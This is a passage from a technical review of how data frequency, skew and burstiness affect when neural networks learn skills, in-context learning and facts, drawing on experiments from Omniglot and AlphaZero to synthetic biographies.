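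The extra examples made the drops happen earlier but did not make them steeper. In the solvable parity model, by contrast, steepness is proportional to frequency. The optimizer may explain some of this difference, since Wang and colleagues used Adam and the parity model assumes plain gradient descent.

They also tried a version of this on real text with a 290-million-parameter model. They gave more weight to passages with many tokens whose learning times fell in the next stretch of training, and the validation loss fell 11% faster. This gain was much smaller, although they could reweight only whole passages, which mix tokens with very different learning times.

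### The implicit curriculum

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies the order in which models learn tasks rather than tokens. Its "implicit curriculum hypothesis" is that models learn skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations built from them, even though nobody arranges the training data in that order. The paper compares ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

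The tests consisted of 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks, most of which chained simple steps together. For example, one simple task turns "run" into "running", another capitalizes a word, and the composite turns "run" into "RUNNING". In the main analysis, a model counted as having learned a task at the first checkpoint where it got at least 80% of the answers exactly right. Each model had only about 20 checkpoints, spread over up to a trillion tokens, so the results can show the order in which models learned the tasks but very little about how suddenly they learned them.

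The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across the 45 pairs of models (range 0.64 to 0.93). Copying came first, along with simple cases of identifying whom a pronoun refers to. Changes of case, word endings and translation followed, and many composite tasks came late or not at all. The agreement between models depends on using the same pass mark for all of them. When Liu and colleagues instead set the mark at a fixed fraction of each model's own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They suggest that a weak model can reach half of a low best score early without being able to do the task, which seems a fair reason to prefer the shared mark.

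Composite tasks usually came after their components, but there were many exceptions. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite appeared after both components or at the same checkpoint as the later one. Widely spaced checkpoints make such ties likely. In 19 cases the composite appeared before one component, and in three it appeared before both.

The scoring also puts composites at a disadvantage. A model that gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole chain right only 72% of the time. It therefore passes the accuracy threshold on both components but not on the composite, even if chaining the steps takes no extra learning.

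It is unclear how much of this order comes from frequency, because Liu and colleagues did not measure how often each task comes up in the training data. Large collections of web text probably resemble one another in what is common and what is rare, so either frequency or difficulty would lead to a similar order across models. The most relevant comparison is between Amber and Crystal, two models with 7 billion parameters from the LLM360 project. Amber's training data were mostly natural language and Crystal's leaned towards code, yet their orders had a correlation of 0.87. This is some evidence against frequency as the main influence, though these tasks may come up about as often in both datasets.

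Another result is evidence against treating skills as independent. Liu and colleagues predicted the learning curve of each of 26 composite tasks from the curves of other tasks that produced similar internal activations in the model. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When they used only the simple tasks, the errors grew for every model, so composite tasks share something that their components lack.

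### Combining frequency with difficulty

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, put frequency and difficulty into one formula. They start from the quantization model's discrete skills. Suppose that a fraction p of the examples need a certain skill, that each of those examples pushes the network towards it by an amount g, and that the network has a distance d to go. With learning rate η, each step makes progress of about ηpg, so the time needed is

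$$T \approx \frac{d}{\eta\, p\, g} \;\propto\; \frac{\kappa}{p}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{d}{g}$$

They call p the *demand* for the skill and κ its *conditional complexity*, or how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do. For instance, learning to square a number makes it much easier to learn to compute x⁸. The earlier 1/p rule is the special case in which all skills are equally hard to learn.

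In this account, a change in frequency can reverse the order of learning. Suppose 1% of examples need a component with a difficulty of 1, so its waiting time is 1/0.01 = 100. Suppose also that the composite has a difficulty of 4 if the network learns it directly. If 1.1% of examples need the composite, its waiting time is 4/0.011, or about 364, so the network learns the component first. If 5% need the composite, its waiting time falls to 4/0.05 = 80, and the network learns it before the component.

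Minniti and colleagues found such a reversal in small networks trained on parity tasks arranged in two levels, where the answer to each "child" task combined a parity of its own with the answer to its "parent" task. When child questions were 1.1 times as common as parent questions, the networks learned the parent tasks first. When child questions were five times as common, the networks learned most of the child tasks first. Unlike in the arithmetic mixtures, the harder tasks here were the more common ones, and a large enough difference in frequency reversed the order of learning. The exceptions that Liu and colleagues found could have the same cause, but checking that would require task frequencies for the models' training data.

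Without the hierarchy, frequency mattered most. On 64 parity tasks of equal difficulty, the correlation between a task's frequency and its acquisition time was −0.80. The loss on each task fell sharply, while the average loss took about 23 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical task. In another experiment, each task combined its own parity with one that all the tasks shared. The loss on one task fell partway when the network learned one parity, levelled off, and fell again when it learned the other. The loss on a token that depends on several skills might also fall in stages.

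Parity is a favourable case for this theory because partial knowledge of the answer is useless. Minniti and colleagues also trained a small transformer to turn numerals into English number names, and split its training into 22 components by grouping predictions that improved together. Later components tended to be less frequent and involve more of the network, as the formula predicts, though the amount of network involved is a rough measure of difficulty. They have not tested the theory on natural language, and say it is unclear whether it extends to complex skills that may develop gradually.

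### AlphaZero, where the common positions are the hard ones

Researchers can use board games to separate frequency from difficulty without designing the data. The program AlphaZero learns a game by playing against itself, using a neural network to judge positions and suggest moves. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted how often each position came up in its games of Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to complete a line. The counts followed Zipf's law with s between about 0.8 and 1.0.

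The law follows from the way games branch. If every turn offers seven equally likely moves and no two sequences lead to the same position, there are 7 positions after one move, each reached in a seventh of games, and 49 after two moves, each reached in a forty-ninth. Each move multiplies the number of positions by seven and divides the frequency of each by seven, so frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank. Typing at random produces Zipfian "words" for the same reason. Random play in the real games also gave a power law, so skilled play isn't the cause.

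The most common positions are therefore the openings, which are also the hardest to evaluate because so much of the game lies ahead. When a conventional program solved Connect Four by search, the time it needed per position fell exponentially with frequency rank. Yet AlphaZero's networks judged common positions more accurately than rare ones, even when Neumann and Gros scored them against the solver's correct values. In this case, frequency mattered more than difficulty, at least if positions that are hard to search are also hard for a network to learn.

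Neumann and Gros say that the agents reduce their loss in descending order of frequency. For Connect Four, though, their evidence is how accurate networks of different sizes were on common and rare positions, not when they learned each one. The loss also rose smoothly as positions became rarer. Under the quantization model, it should be low for every position above some frequency and high for every position below it. Neumann and Gros suggest that positions are not separate skills, since a network can apply what it learns about one position to others like it.

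The exponents don't fit the theory either. When s is at or below 1, the predicted exponent for model size, s − 1, is zero or negative, but the agents' playing strength improved as a power of network size. This isn't a strict contradiction, because strength is measured from match results rather than loss, but the theory and the results agree only in their general pattern.

In checkers and the African game of Oware, by contrast, larger networks played worse beyond a certain size. Players of these games remove pieces from the board, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. These endings are common in the data but matter little for winning, because a short search is enough to play them well. In Oware, they appear as a bump in the frequency curve after about rank 100. The larger Oware networks evaluated endings more accurately than the smaller ones did, but openings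 less accurately. In the largest, the loss on openings fell at first, then rose late in training.

So the network forgot common and important positions while it learned others, which cannot happen in either the quantization model or the thousand-item calculation. Neumann and Gros propose that openings are easier to forget because their value changes as the players improve, while the correct value of an ending stays fixed. They also report that removing the late turns from the training data did not solve the problem. There are only four games to compare, so the link between unusual frequency curves and worse play in large networks remains a correlation.

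### Sudden learning as a matter of chance

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* offers a different explanation of sudden jumps. Researchers usually train one model of each size. If whether training finds a solution depends on the random seed (which sets the initial weights and the order of the data), then a jump between two sizes may only mean that the smaller run was unlucky and the larger one was lucky. Suppose the chance of success is 30% for a small model, 60% for a medium one and 90% for a large one. If each is trained once, there is a 38% chance that the small model fails and the other two succeed, which looks like an ability that appears at medium size.

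The main evidence is the addition experiment mentioned earlier, in which scores fell into two clusters. The researchers trained 200 small transformers of each size, and as size increased, the share of runs in the successful cluster rose gradually while the most common score jumped. With the width fixed, no runs were highly successful below three layers, and most runs succeeded only at considerably greater depths. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, an earlier version of the work, reports that extra layers mainly raised the chance of success, while extra width improved the scores of successful runs.

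The share of relevant training data had a similar effect to size. The researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter language model, randomized part of its final layers 80 times, and retrained each copy on news mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When the questions made up 5% of the data, nearly every copy scored close to zero because it failed to answer in the required format. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around chance or better. The frequency of a task can therefore change the odds that a model learns it within a given amount of training.

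The two accounts differ on what should happen when researchers repeat a run with a new seed. If frequency and difficulty determine when a model learns a skill, it should learn that skill at about the same point in every run. In Wang and colleagues' examples from three runs, the loss on a given token fell at similar times. The distribution of overall training loss across the 80 Qwen copies also had a single smooth peak, although that of their losses on MMLU questions did not. Chance seems to matter less for ordinary prediction than for abilities that the training data don't determine or support only weakly.

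Rare examples alone can't explain all the failures. The addition networks had already converged on their training data, so too little training alone doesn't explain why some failed on longer numbers. In another experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, the correct grammatical one and a shortcut based on word order. The researchers varied the share of other sentences that favoured the correct rule, and some networks learned the shortcut even when that share was 100%.

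The MMLU result is harder to interpret because the researchers compared the copies only at the end of training. A copy that would have learned the format with twice as much training looks the same as one that never would. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines the timing in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. On certain tasks, performance rose sharply at a random point in training, when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to.

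Frequency could still matter if learning is partly random, and the variation between runs would show how random it is. In the thousand-item calculation, a model learns an item at its hundredth exposure, so the time needed varies by only about 10% between runs. Suppose instead that each exposure has a 1% chance of triggering the jump. The average wait is still 100 exposures, and halving an item's frequency still doubles the expected time. But 37% of runs would not have learned the item after 100 exposures, and 13% would not have learned it after 200.

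## In-context learning from skewed sequences of images and labels

A large language model given the prompt "blick: 7; dax: 4; blick:" will usually continue with 7, although neither word appeared in its training data. This is in-context learning, in which the model answers from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. In-weights learning instead relies on what training has stored in the weights. The parity tasks and the token learning times concerned in-weights learning, which rarity makes harder. Rarity might help in-context learning, because a model gains more from using the context when it has not memorised the answer.

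*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with images. Its results support a narrower claim than the one people often cite it for, which is that Zipfian data produce in-context learning.

### A task with two solutions

Chan and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence had eight images, each followed by its numeric label, and then a ninth image, the query. A 12-layer transformer had to predict the query's label. Each character, or class, kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels. But in most sequences the query's class also appeared three times among the eight examples, so the network could instead find a matching image and copy its label. Another class also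 appeared three times in these sequences, so the network couldn't succeed by naming the most frequent label.

On these sequences both strategies give the right answer, so training accuracy doesn't reveal which one a network uses. Chan and colleagues therefore wrote two tests that each allow only one of them:

- The in-context test shows four drawings each of two classes that the network has never seen. Each sequence assigns the labels 0 and 1 to them at random, so memory is no help. The researchers compared only the network's scores for those two labels, which puts chance at 1/2.
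- The in-weights test keeps the labels from training but leaves the query's class out of the context, so copying is no help. The network has to choose among all the labels, and chance is usually 1/1,600.

The two scores are therefore not comparable. An accuracy of 60% is only a little better than guessing on the in-context test, but on the in-weights test it means the network has memorised most of the classes.

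### Burstiness and the number of classes

Burstiness is the tendency of an item to appear several times close together and then disappear for a long time. The name of a small town may appear six times in one news story and then not again for months. Chan and colleagues varied burstiness by changing the share of sequences in which the query's class recurred in the context. In the other sequences, they drew all the images at random, so the context rarely contained the answer. A larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning.

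Increasing the number of classes had a similar effect. With 90% of sequences bursty, in-context learning improved as the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which the researchers reached by rotating and flipping the images. In-weights learning declined. The rarity of each class doesn't fully explain this decline, because even after the same number of exposures to each class, the network trained on 1,600 classes had memorised far less than networks trained on fewer.

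In-context learning needed both burstiness and many classes. It was stronger when each class had several possible labels, with one used consistently within a sequence, and when the drawings within a class varied more. Both changes make labels less useful or harder to memorise. The architecture also mattered, since recurrent networks of similar size never did better than chance on the in-context test.

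In all these experiments every class was equally common. Strong in-context learning therefore appeared at s = 0, with no skew at all.

### What the skew exponent changes

Chan and colleagues then varied the skew by changing the Zipf exponent, s, with 12,800 classes and 90% of sequences bursty. They trained three networks at each exponent and averaged their accuracy between steps 400,000 and 500,000. At s = 0, the networks learned in context but showed no measurable memorisation. As s rose, in-context learning fell and in-weights learning of the ten most common classes rose. At s = 1, the networks did well on both tests. At s = 3, where three classes supplied 97% of the data, even in-weights learning of the ten most common classes declined.

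Some arithmetic with the Zipfian formula shows why the balance might lie near 1 in this setting.

| Skew exponent s | Share of draws from the 10 most common classes | Classes more common than at s = 0 | Average wait for the class at rank 6,400, in draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | none | 12,800 |
| 1 | 29% | about 1,275 | about 64,000 |
| 2 | 94% | about 88 | about 67 million |
| 3 | 99.6% | about 22 | about 315 billion |

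At s = 1, the top ten classes recur often enough to memorise, but 71% of draws still come from other classes, so copying labels from the context remains useful. At s = 2, only 6% of draws come from outside the top ten, so a network that has memorised those ten labels gains little from copying.

In this experiment, in-context learning was strongest without skew and weakened as skew increased. With moderate skew, the model also memorized the common classes and kept most of its in-context ability. The mistaken belief that skew itself produces in-context learning probably comes from the long tail of rare classes in skewed data, which Chan and colleagues credit with encouraging the ability. But a uniform distribution over 12,800 classes also consists of rare classes, without any skew.

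Accuracy on the rare classes stayed at chance at every exponent, so the networks did not memorise these classes as a group. But "rare" here means every class outside the ten most common, so the result doesn't show where memorisation stopped. A network that had perfectly memorised the next 100 most common classes would still score only about 0.8% on a test drawn evenly from all 12,790 rare classes.

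The success at s = 1 also depends partly on the scoring. The s = 1 networks could tell which of the two labels in the context was right, but when Chan and colleagues let them choose among all the labels, they did considerably worse, though still better than chance, because they often gave a label that wasn't in the context. One difficulty was that the two labels, 0 and 1, had belonged to the two most common classes in training, so the networks had to override those associations.

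### In-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps, but Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained most of their networks for 50 million. They began with 1,600 equally common classes and made every sequence bursty, so the networks could always solve the task by copying a label from the context. In-context accuracy peaked and then declined, while in-weights accuracy rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. The decline was slower with more classes, but deeper networks showed no consistent advantage. In-context learning also faded when the researchers replaced the images with word representations from LLaMA, a family of language models.

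With s = 1, in-context learning peaked much later and then declined gently, and with s = 2 it never appeared. Moderate skew therefore delayed both when the ability appeared and when it faded, so comparing networks at a single checkpoint can mislead. A network trained on uniform data may be better at in-context learning early in training, while the network trained at s = 1 may be better much later simply because its ability has had less time to fade.

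The high in-weights scores in this experiment also call for caution, because Singh and colleagues tested in-weights learning with the same class frequencies as in training. At s = 2, a network that had learned only the ten most common classes would score about 94%.

These results also weaken the case that s = 1 lets a network keep both in-context and in-weights learning. The researchers concluded that only stopping training at the right time effectively preserved both abilities in one network. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, preserved in-context learning throughout training, but the network then learned little or nothing in its weights. They ran each setting with only two random seeds, though both gave similar results.

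### How the two strategies compete and cooperate

The 2023 experiments suggested that memorisation and in-context learning compete for space inside the network. Wider networks lost in-context learning more slowly. Extra width also helped networks trained only to memorise, but gave no consistent benefit to those trained only to learn in context. Singh and colleagues inferred that width slowed this loss by reducing competition, rather than by improving in-context learning directly.

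In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) traced the change in a two-layer transformer, which was small enough to analyze part by part. Each sequence contained two image-label pairs and a query, drawn from 12,800 classes.

Suppose that training always pairs one character with label 3 and another with label 8, and that a test sequence swaps them. If the query is the first character, copying the label of the matching image gives 8, while recalling the label from training gives 3. Partway through training the network answered 8, but by the end it answered 3. Yet when the correct label was missing from the context, its accuracy was barely above chance. The network had therefore come to use stored associations to choose among the labels in the context. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights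 learning.

The earlier strategy relied on induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that determines which earlier positions feed into the current one. In the first layer, heads pass information about each image to the position of the label that follows it. An induction head in the second layer then finds the label whose image matches the query and copies that label to the output. As the network changed strategy, the first-layer heads stopped attending to the preceding image and attended to the current position instead. The second layer still copied labels from the context, but selected them using stored associations between images and labels.

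Singh and colleagues confirmed this by swapping parts between checkpoints. Once the second layer had formed, replacing it with its final version barely changed the network's behaviour. Freezing the first layer at a given checkpoint kept the network on the strategy it was using then.

Because the strategies share the second layer, learning one can help with the other. When the labels were reshuffled in every sequence, so that copying was the only solution, networks trained from scratch got stuck on a long plateau. They learned quickly if they were given the second layer of a network that had finished ordinary training. A second layer from a network trained only on the memory strategy also worked, but only if it was taken between about 10 and 32 million training sequences. Once the memory strategy had fully formed, switching a network trained only on that strategy to bursty data no longer produced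 in-context learning.

A small mathematical model reproduces the rise and fall. It trains four vectors, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, towards target values marked with stars, by gradient descent on

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

The product *a* ⊗ *b* ⊗ *c* stands for in-context learning, and *d* ⊗ *b* ⊗ *c* stands for the memory strategy. Each product multiplies every entry of each vector by every entry of the others. The two products share *b* and *c*, just as the real strategies share the second layer. Learning one factor helps little until the others are learned, which produces a plateau, as the product of two parameters did in the solvable parity model. The α term penalises having both *a* and *d*, and μ makes in-context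 learning slightly worse in the long run. In the simulation, *a* had 20 entries and *d* had 160, which made *d* slower to learn. The vector *a* almost reached its target, then fell back to zero as *d* replaced it.

With μ = 0, the faster strategy stays permanently. Singh and colleagues reasoned that in-context learning was at a disadvantage because the matching image was a different drawing of the same character, and so only an imperfect match for the query. When they made the two images identical, in-context learning persisted in the small network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one.

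This account fits the effects of skew, although the main 2025 experiments did not vary skew. In-context learning appears only if the memory strategy forms slowly enough. At s = 2, a network can cover most of the training data by memorising a few classes, so the memory strategy may be complete before copying starts. At s = 1, most of the data still comes from classes that take a long time to memorise, which would explain the gentle decline. It is less clear why the peak also comes so late.

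### Both abilities in one network, and in people

The result at s = 1 was an average over three networks, which could hide a mix of networks that only learned in context and networks that only memorised. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, argue that this is what happens. They trained small transformers and found that the networks learned in context when the data was uniform and memorised when it was strongly skewed, with the switch close to s = 1. No network learned both strategies properly at any exponent, and larger networks gave the same result. A few networks at s = 1 seemed to have learned both, but they were picking a random label from the context, which raises the chance of guessing right from one in ten to about one in seven.

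This doesn't fully explain away the earlier finding. If half of Chan and colleagues' networks had been pure copiers and half pure memorisers, the averages would have been roughly 75% on the in-context test and 50% on the in-weights test for common classes. Neither average is very high, though each network's individual results would be better evidence.

The same researchers gave the task to four groups of 30 people. Each trial showed seven images and seven numbers alternating in a ring, with a query image in the middle. The right answer was always the number three steps clockwise from the copy of the query image in the ring. Nobody told the participants this rule, so they could either work it out or memorise the number for each image.

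| Training data for the human groups | Accuracy with new images (in context) | Accuracy from memory (in weights) |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| s = 4 | 17.0% | 97.4% |

The switch again came near s = 1, and a preregistered replication with new participants showed the same pattern. Skew changed how people solved the task but had no detectable effect on their accuracy during training.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield then built a non-Zipfian mixture, drawing half of the queries uniformly and half with s = 2. Of 50 transformers trained on it, 31 did well on both tests, as did 17 of 50 people.

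Raising a single exponent shifts probability from the tail to the head, whereas the mixture keeps a head common enough to memorise and a tail heavy enough to make the rule worth learning.

The order of the data affected people and transformers differently. People who saw the varied images before the repetitive ones did better with new images than people who saw them in the reverse order, and the two groups did equally well from memory. The transformers forgot whichever strategy they had learned first.

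Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, found single networks with both abilities on purely Zipfian data, but at higher exponents. They trained networks on transitive inference, such as inferring that A ranks above C when A ranks above B and B ranks above C. The training data contained 100 orderings of the same items, each with its own cue, and they tested 14 exponents from 0 to 10. As the skew rose, accuracy fell on new orderings shown in the context and rose on memorised ones. Between s = 2 and s = 4, the same networks did well on both.

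In the image task, s = 2 had prevented in-context learning. A likely reason for the difference is that 90% of Russin and colleagues' training sequences included worked reasoning steps, which the networks learned to reproduce. This taught the in-context method directly, whereas the image task did not. The smaller number of items can't explain the difference, because at s = 2 the most common item makes up about 61% of draws whether there are 100 items or 12,800. Russin and colleagues' result is good evidence that the two abilities can coexist under heavy skew, but weaker evidence about when in-context learning emerges without being taught.

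The skew varied only in the experiments on networks. In a separate experiment, 40 people learned one ordering of items. As the distance in rank between two items grew, people became more accurate on familiar items but less accurate on new items shown in the context. Networks showed the same reversal, which fits a quick comparison of stored ranks for familiar items and step-by-step reasoning for new ones.

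### Skewed tasks instead of skewed items

Copying a label is a simple form of in-context learning. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) studies a harder form, in which the answer is not in the context. Each of three tasks assigns its own labels to the same 64 classes of item. The network sees four labelled examples from one task and then a different item. It has to infer the task from the examples and recall the label that task assigns to the new item.

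When all tasks were equally common, accuracy rose in three steps. It first levelled off at 30–40%, when the network ignored the context and in effect guessed the task. It reached about 75% when the network used the labels in the context but not their pairing with items, and 100% when it also used the pairing.

Skewing the tasks barely changed the average curve but considerably changed the curves for individual tasks. At s = 1 the three tasks supply about 55%, 27% and 18% of the data. The network memorised the most common task first. It skipped that stage on the other two and improved on them only when it learned to use the full context. The average curve does not show this because a network that always answers as if the most common task applied is nearly always right on that task and nearly always wrong on the other two, so its accuracy averaged equally over the tasks is still about a third.

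When Minegishi and colleagues skewed the items instead, the network tended to skip one or both of the early plateaus. They suggest that skew makes the pairs harder to memorise, so the network starts using the context sooner. The effect seems opposite to the one with Omniglot, where a memorised label was always correct. Here an item's label depends on the task, so memorising the common items can't replace using the context.

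### From images to text

Induction heads also form in language models, early in training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on a billion tokens of English web text to find out when. They tested each model on a random string of tokens repeated twice, and measured how strongly its heads attended to the token that had come next the first time. The number of training updates before the heads formed followed

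$$U \approx \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where B is the number of passages in each update and C is the length of a passage in tokens. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates (46 million tokens) for B = 16, and about 780 updates (410 million tokens) for B = 512. Model size made no significant difference. An acquisition time measured in tokens can therefore change almost ninefold with the batch size alone, while the text stays the same.

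When more passages contained repeated pairs of adjacent tokens, induction heads became stronger but did not begin to form significantly earlier or later. When only 30% of passages contained such repeats, no induction heads formed. In experiments with artificial token sequences, the outcome depended mainly on how often pairs recurred and how reliably the same token followed. The overall shape of the token distribution mattered only in borderline cases.

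In these findings, as in the Omniglot experiments, burstiness matters more than skew. Skew could still contribute indirectly, because common tokens recur more often within a passage. But many of the most common words, such as "the", are not reliably followed by the same word. Induction heads also account for only part of in-context learning, and Aoyama and colleagues cite work that attributes the ability to learn from a few examples mainly to other attention heads.

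Han and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, searched a language model's pretraining text for the passages that most improved in-context learning. These passages had a flatter token distribution than random ones, with more of the probability on rare tokens. This result agrees in direction with the Omniglot sweep, in which less skew meant better in-context learning, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that more Zipfian text is better for it. But Han and colleagues selected passages rather than changing their token frequencies, so the rare tokens may only accompany something else that helps, such as unusual subject matter or context that is difficult to use.

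## Synthetic biographies and the plateau before facts are learned

Induction heads help a model only with material already in its context. If the context doesn't say where someone was born, the model needs the fact in its weights, and rare facts are harder to learn. This effect is hard to measure in natural text, because nobody knows exactly how often a web corpus states a given fact, or whether a model could have guessed it from related ones. Researchers therefore invent people whose details appear nowhere else, and control how often each person appears in the training data.

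### Invented people with known frequencies

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, gave each invented person a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current city. They drew the values independently at random, so a model can learn a person's employer only from text that states it.

Each time a person comes up in training, a program writes a new biography with one sentence per attribute, in random order. A typical sentence might be "Mara Lund Okafor holds a degree in statistics." The program has 25 sentence patterns for each attribute. For each person, training uses 20 of them and the test uses the other five, so memorising sentences doesn't help. In the standard run, a transformer with 44 million parameters took 16,000 training steps of 128 biographies each. With 64,000 equally common people,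 that makes 32 biographies per person.

The researchers measured the loss on the attribute values alone and compared it with a "no knowledge" baseline. A model that knows the list of 200 universities but nothing about any individual can do no better than assign each university equal probability, which gives a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3. Averaged over the six attributes, the baseline is about 6.8, and a model can only get below it by knowing facts about particular people.

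### What happens during the plateau

Early in training, the model learned which values each attribute can take, and the loss fell to the baseline. The loss then plateaued for a long time. After the plateau, the model began to connect names with attributes, and its accuracy rose gradually. The same three phases appeared with other learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, and in a recurrent network.

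The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. The thousand-item calculation also predicts this, since learning there requires only enough exposures. But Zucchet and colleagues found that during the plateau the model also builds machinery that it uses for every person.

Earlier studies had worked out how trained transformers recall a fact of this kind. An early attention layer combines the parts of the name at the name's last token. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, use the result to look up what the model has stored about that person. A late attention layer then carries the relevant item to the position where the model predicts the answer. Until the late attention layer learns to do this, training spreads the correction for a wrong answer over many irrelevant tokens, and little of it reaches the name.

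To test this explanation, the researchers trained a reference model and saved copies of it during training. They then trained a new model that used the attention patterns of one saved copy throughout. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the reference model's plateau. Patterns from later in the plateau generally worked better than earlier ones. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than those of an untrained network, apparently because the reference model was attending to words such as "degree" instead of the name at that stage.

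This is good evidence that attention is the bottleneck, since the intervention changed only attention. It is less specific about which connection matters. To identify the connection, the researchers relied on correlational evidence that attention from the answer position to the name increased during the plateau.

### Skew shortens the plateau but slows what follows

In all these runs, every person was equally common. Zucchet and colleagues then made the frequencies follow a power law with exponent s, which they varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, for populations from 4,000 to 256,000. Skew shortened the plateau, which was shortest at an s between 0.6 and 0.8 for every population size. Stronger skew lengthened it again, probably because the model overfitted to a few very common people.

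Once the plateau was over, skew became a disadvantage. The test counts everyone equally, so the final score depends largely on people in the tail, who appear less often than they would in balanced data. The power-law formula gives the numbers for the standard run:

| Skew exponent s | Biographies of the most common person | Biographies of the rarest person | Share of people seen more often than at s = 0 |
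|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | none |
| 0.6 | about 9,900 | about 13 | 22% |
| 0.8 | about 50,000 | about 7 | 15% |
| 1 | about 176,000 | about 3 | 9% |

The exponent that gave the most knowledge at the end of training therefore depended on the training budget. With more people or fewer steps, the best distribution was more skewed, because the plateau took up more of the run.

These results do not by themselves show that learning about common people helps a model learn about rare ones. In the thousand-item calculation, where items are independent, a model trained on uniform data has learned nothing after 50,000 draws, while one trained at s = 1 has learned about 66 items. Skew shortens the plateau and improves results from short training there too, only because the model learns a few items early.

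### Starting with a few people

Zucchet and colleagues got better evidence by training a model first on biographies of a small group of people and then on those of the whole population. Within each phase, every person appeared equally often, although people often describe this schedule as starting with skewed data and flattening it. The researchers suggest that enlarging the group gradually might work better, but they did not try it.

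The schedule beat both uniform and power-law training, with the largest gains for large populations. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, each person appeared 16 times on average, and the model reached 94.9% accuracy. To test whether ignoring part of the population would work as well, the researchers trained a model on 83,000 people for the same number of steps, so each person appeared about 25 times. The model learned 97.7% of these people's attributes, but that is only 63.3% of the attributes in the full population.

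The initial group never exceeded 32,000 people. Even if the model knew everything about them, it must have known at least 93% of the attributes of the other 96,000, whom it saw fewer than 16 times each. Uniform training with 16 appearances per person gave a clearly worse result. The number of times the model needs to see a person therefore depends on what it has already learned from other people, which violates the independence assumption. Common skills also help with rare ones in some experiments on multi-step composition, but skew delays learning when models compare countries or people.

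This benefit does not require Zipf's law. A population with one group of equally common "celebrities" and a larger group of equally rare people gave gains similar to a power law's. The size of the gains is less certain than their direction, since most of these results come from one random seed and the researchers tuned each distribution's settings.

The schedule also keeps the initial group in the data throughout. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, well before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, so fine-tuning probably damaged the facts stored in the feed-forward layers. Fine-tuning on rare people who were already in the model's training data did not cause the same collapse.

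### A solvable model of the benefit

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo et al., 2025) explains the shorter plateau with a simpler task. The input is a sequence of T random vectors, each with d entries, and the answer is a fixed linear function of the last one. The network has to learn both the function and to attend to the last vector. At first it attends equally to all T positions, so it gets only a weak signal about the function, and until it has learned something about the function, training doesn't shift its attention toward the last position. Progress on either part speeds up the other, much as the two factors of a skill's strength did in the solvable parity model.

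Suppose that one particular vector now fills the last position in a fraction p of the examples. The length of the plateau is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{T\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}$$

With d = 64, raising p from 0 to 0.5 makes the plateau about four times shorter. The network quickly learns to handle the repeated vector and, in doing so, learns where to look, which helps it with all other vectors. The plateau is shorter even on test data without the repeated vector.

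The advantage of repetition is temporary. Because the network trains less on everything else, over a long enough run it learns the full function more slowly than it would without repetition. Small transformers trained on a more realistic version of the task showed the same trends but did not follow the formula precisely, and repetition also put them at risk of overfitting. Burstiness helps more directly: if the relevant vector appears B times in the same sequence, the plateau in the simple model is about B times shorter.

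### When biographies are a small part of the data

A real training set contains much more than biographies. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) mixed invented biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. The mixing ratio r is the share of training tokens that come from biographies. Each person had five attributes and appeared equally often. The models had the same design as Pythia and ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

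Small changes in r had large effects. For models of 70 million parameters, 320,000 people and 32 billion training tokens, the average accuracy over three seeds was:

| Mixing ratio r | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

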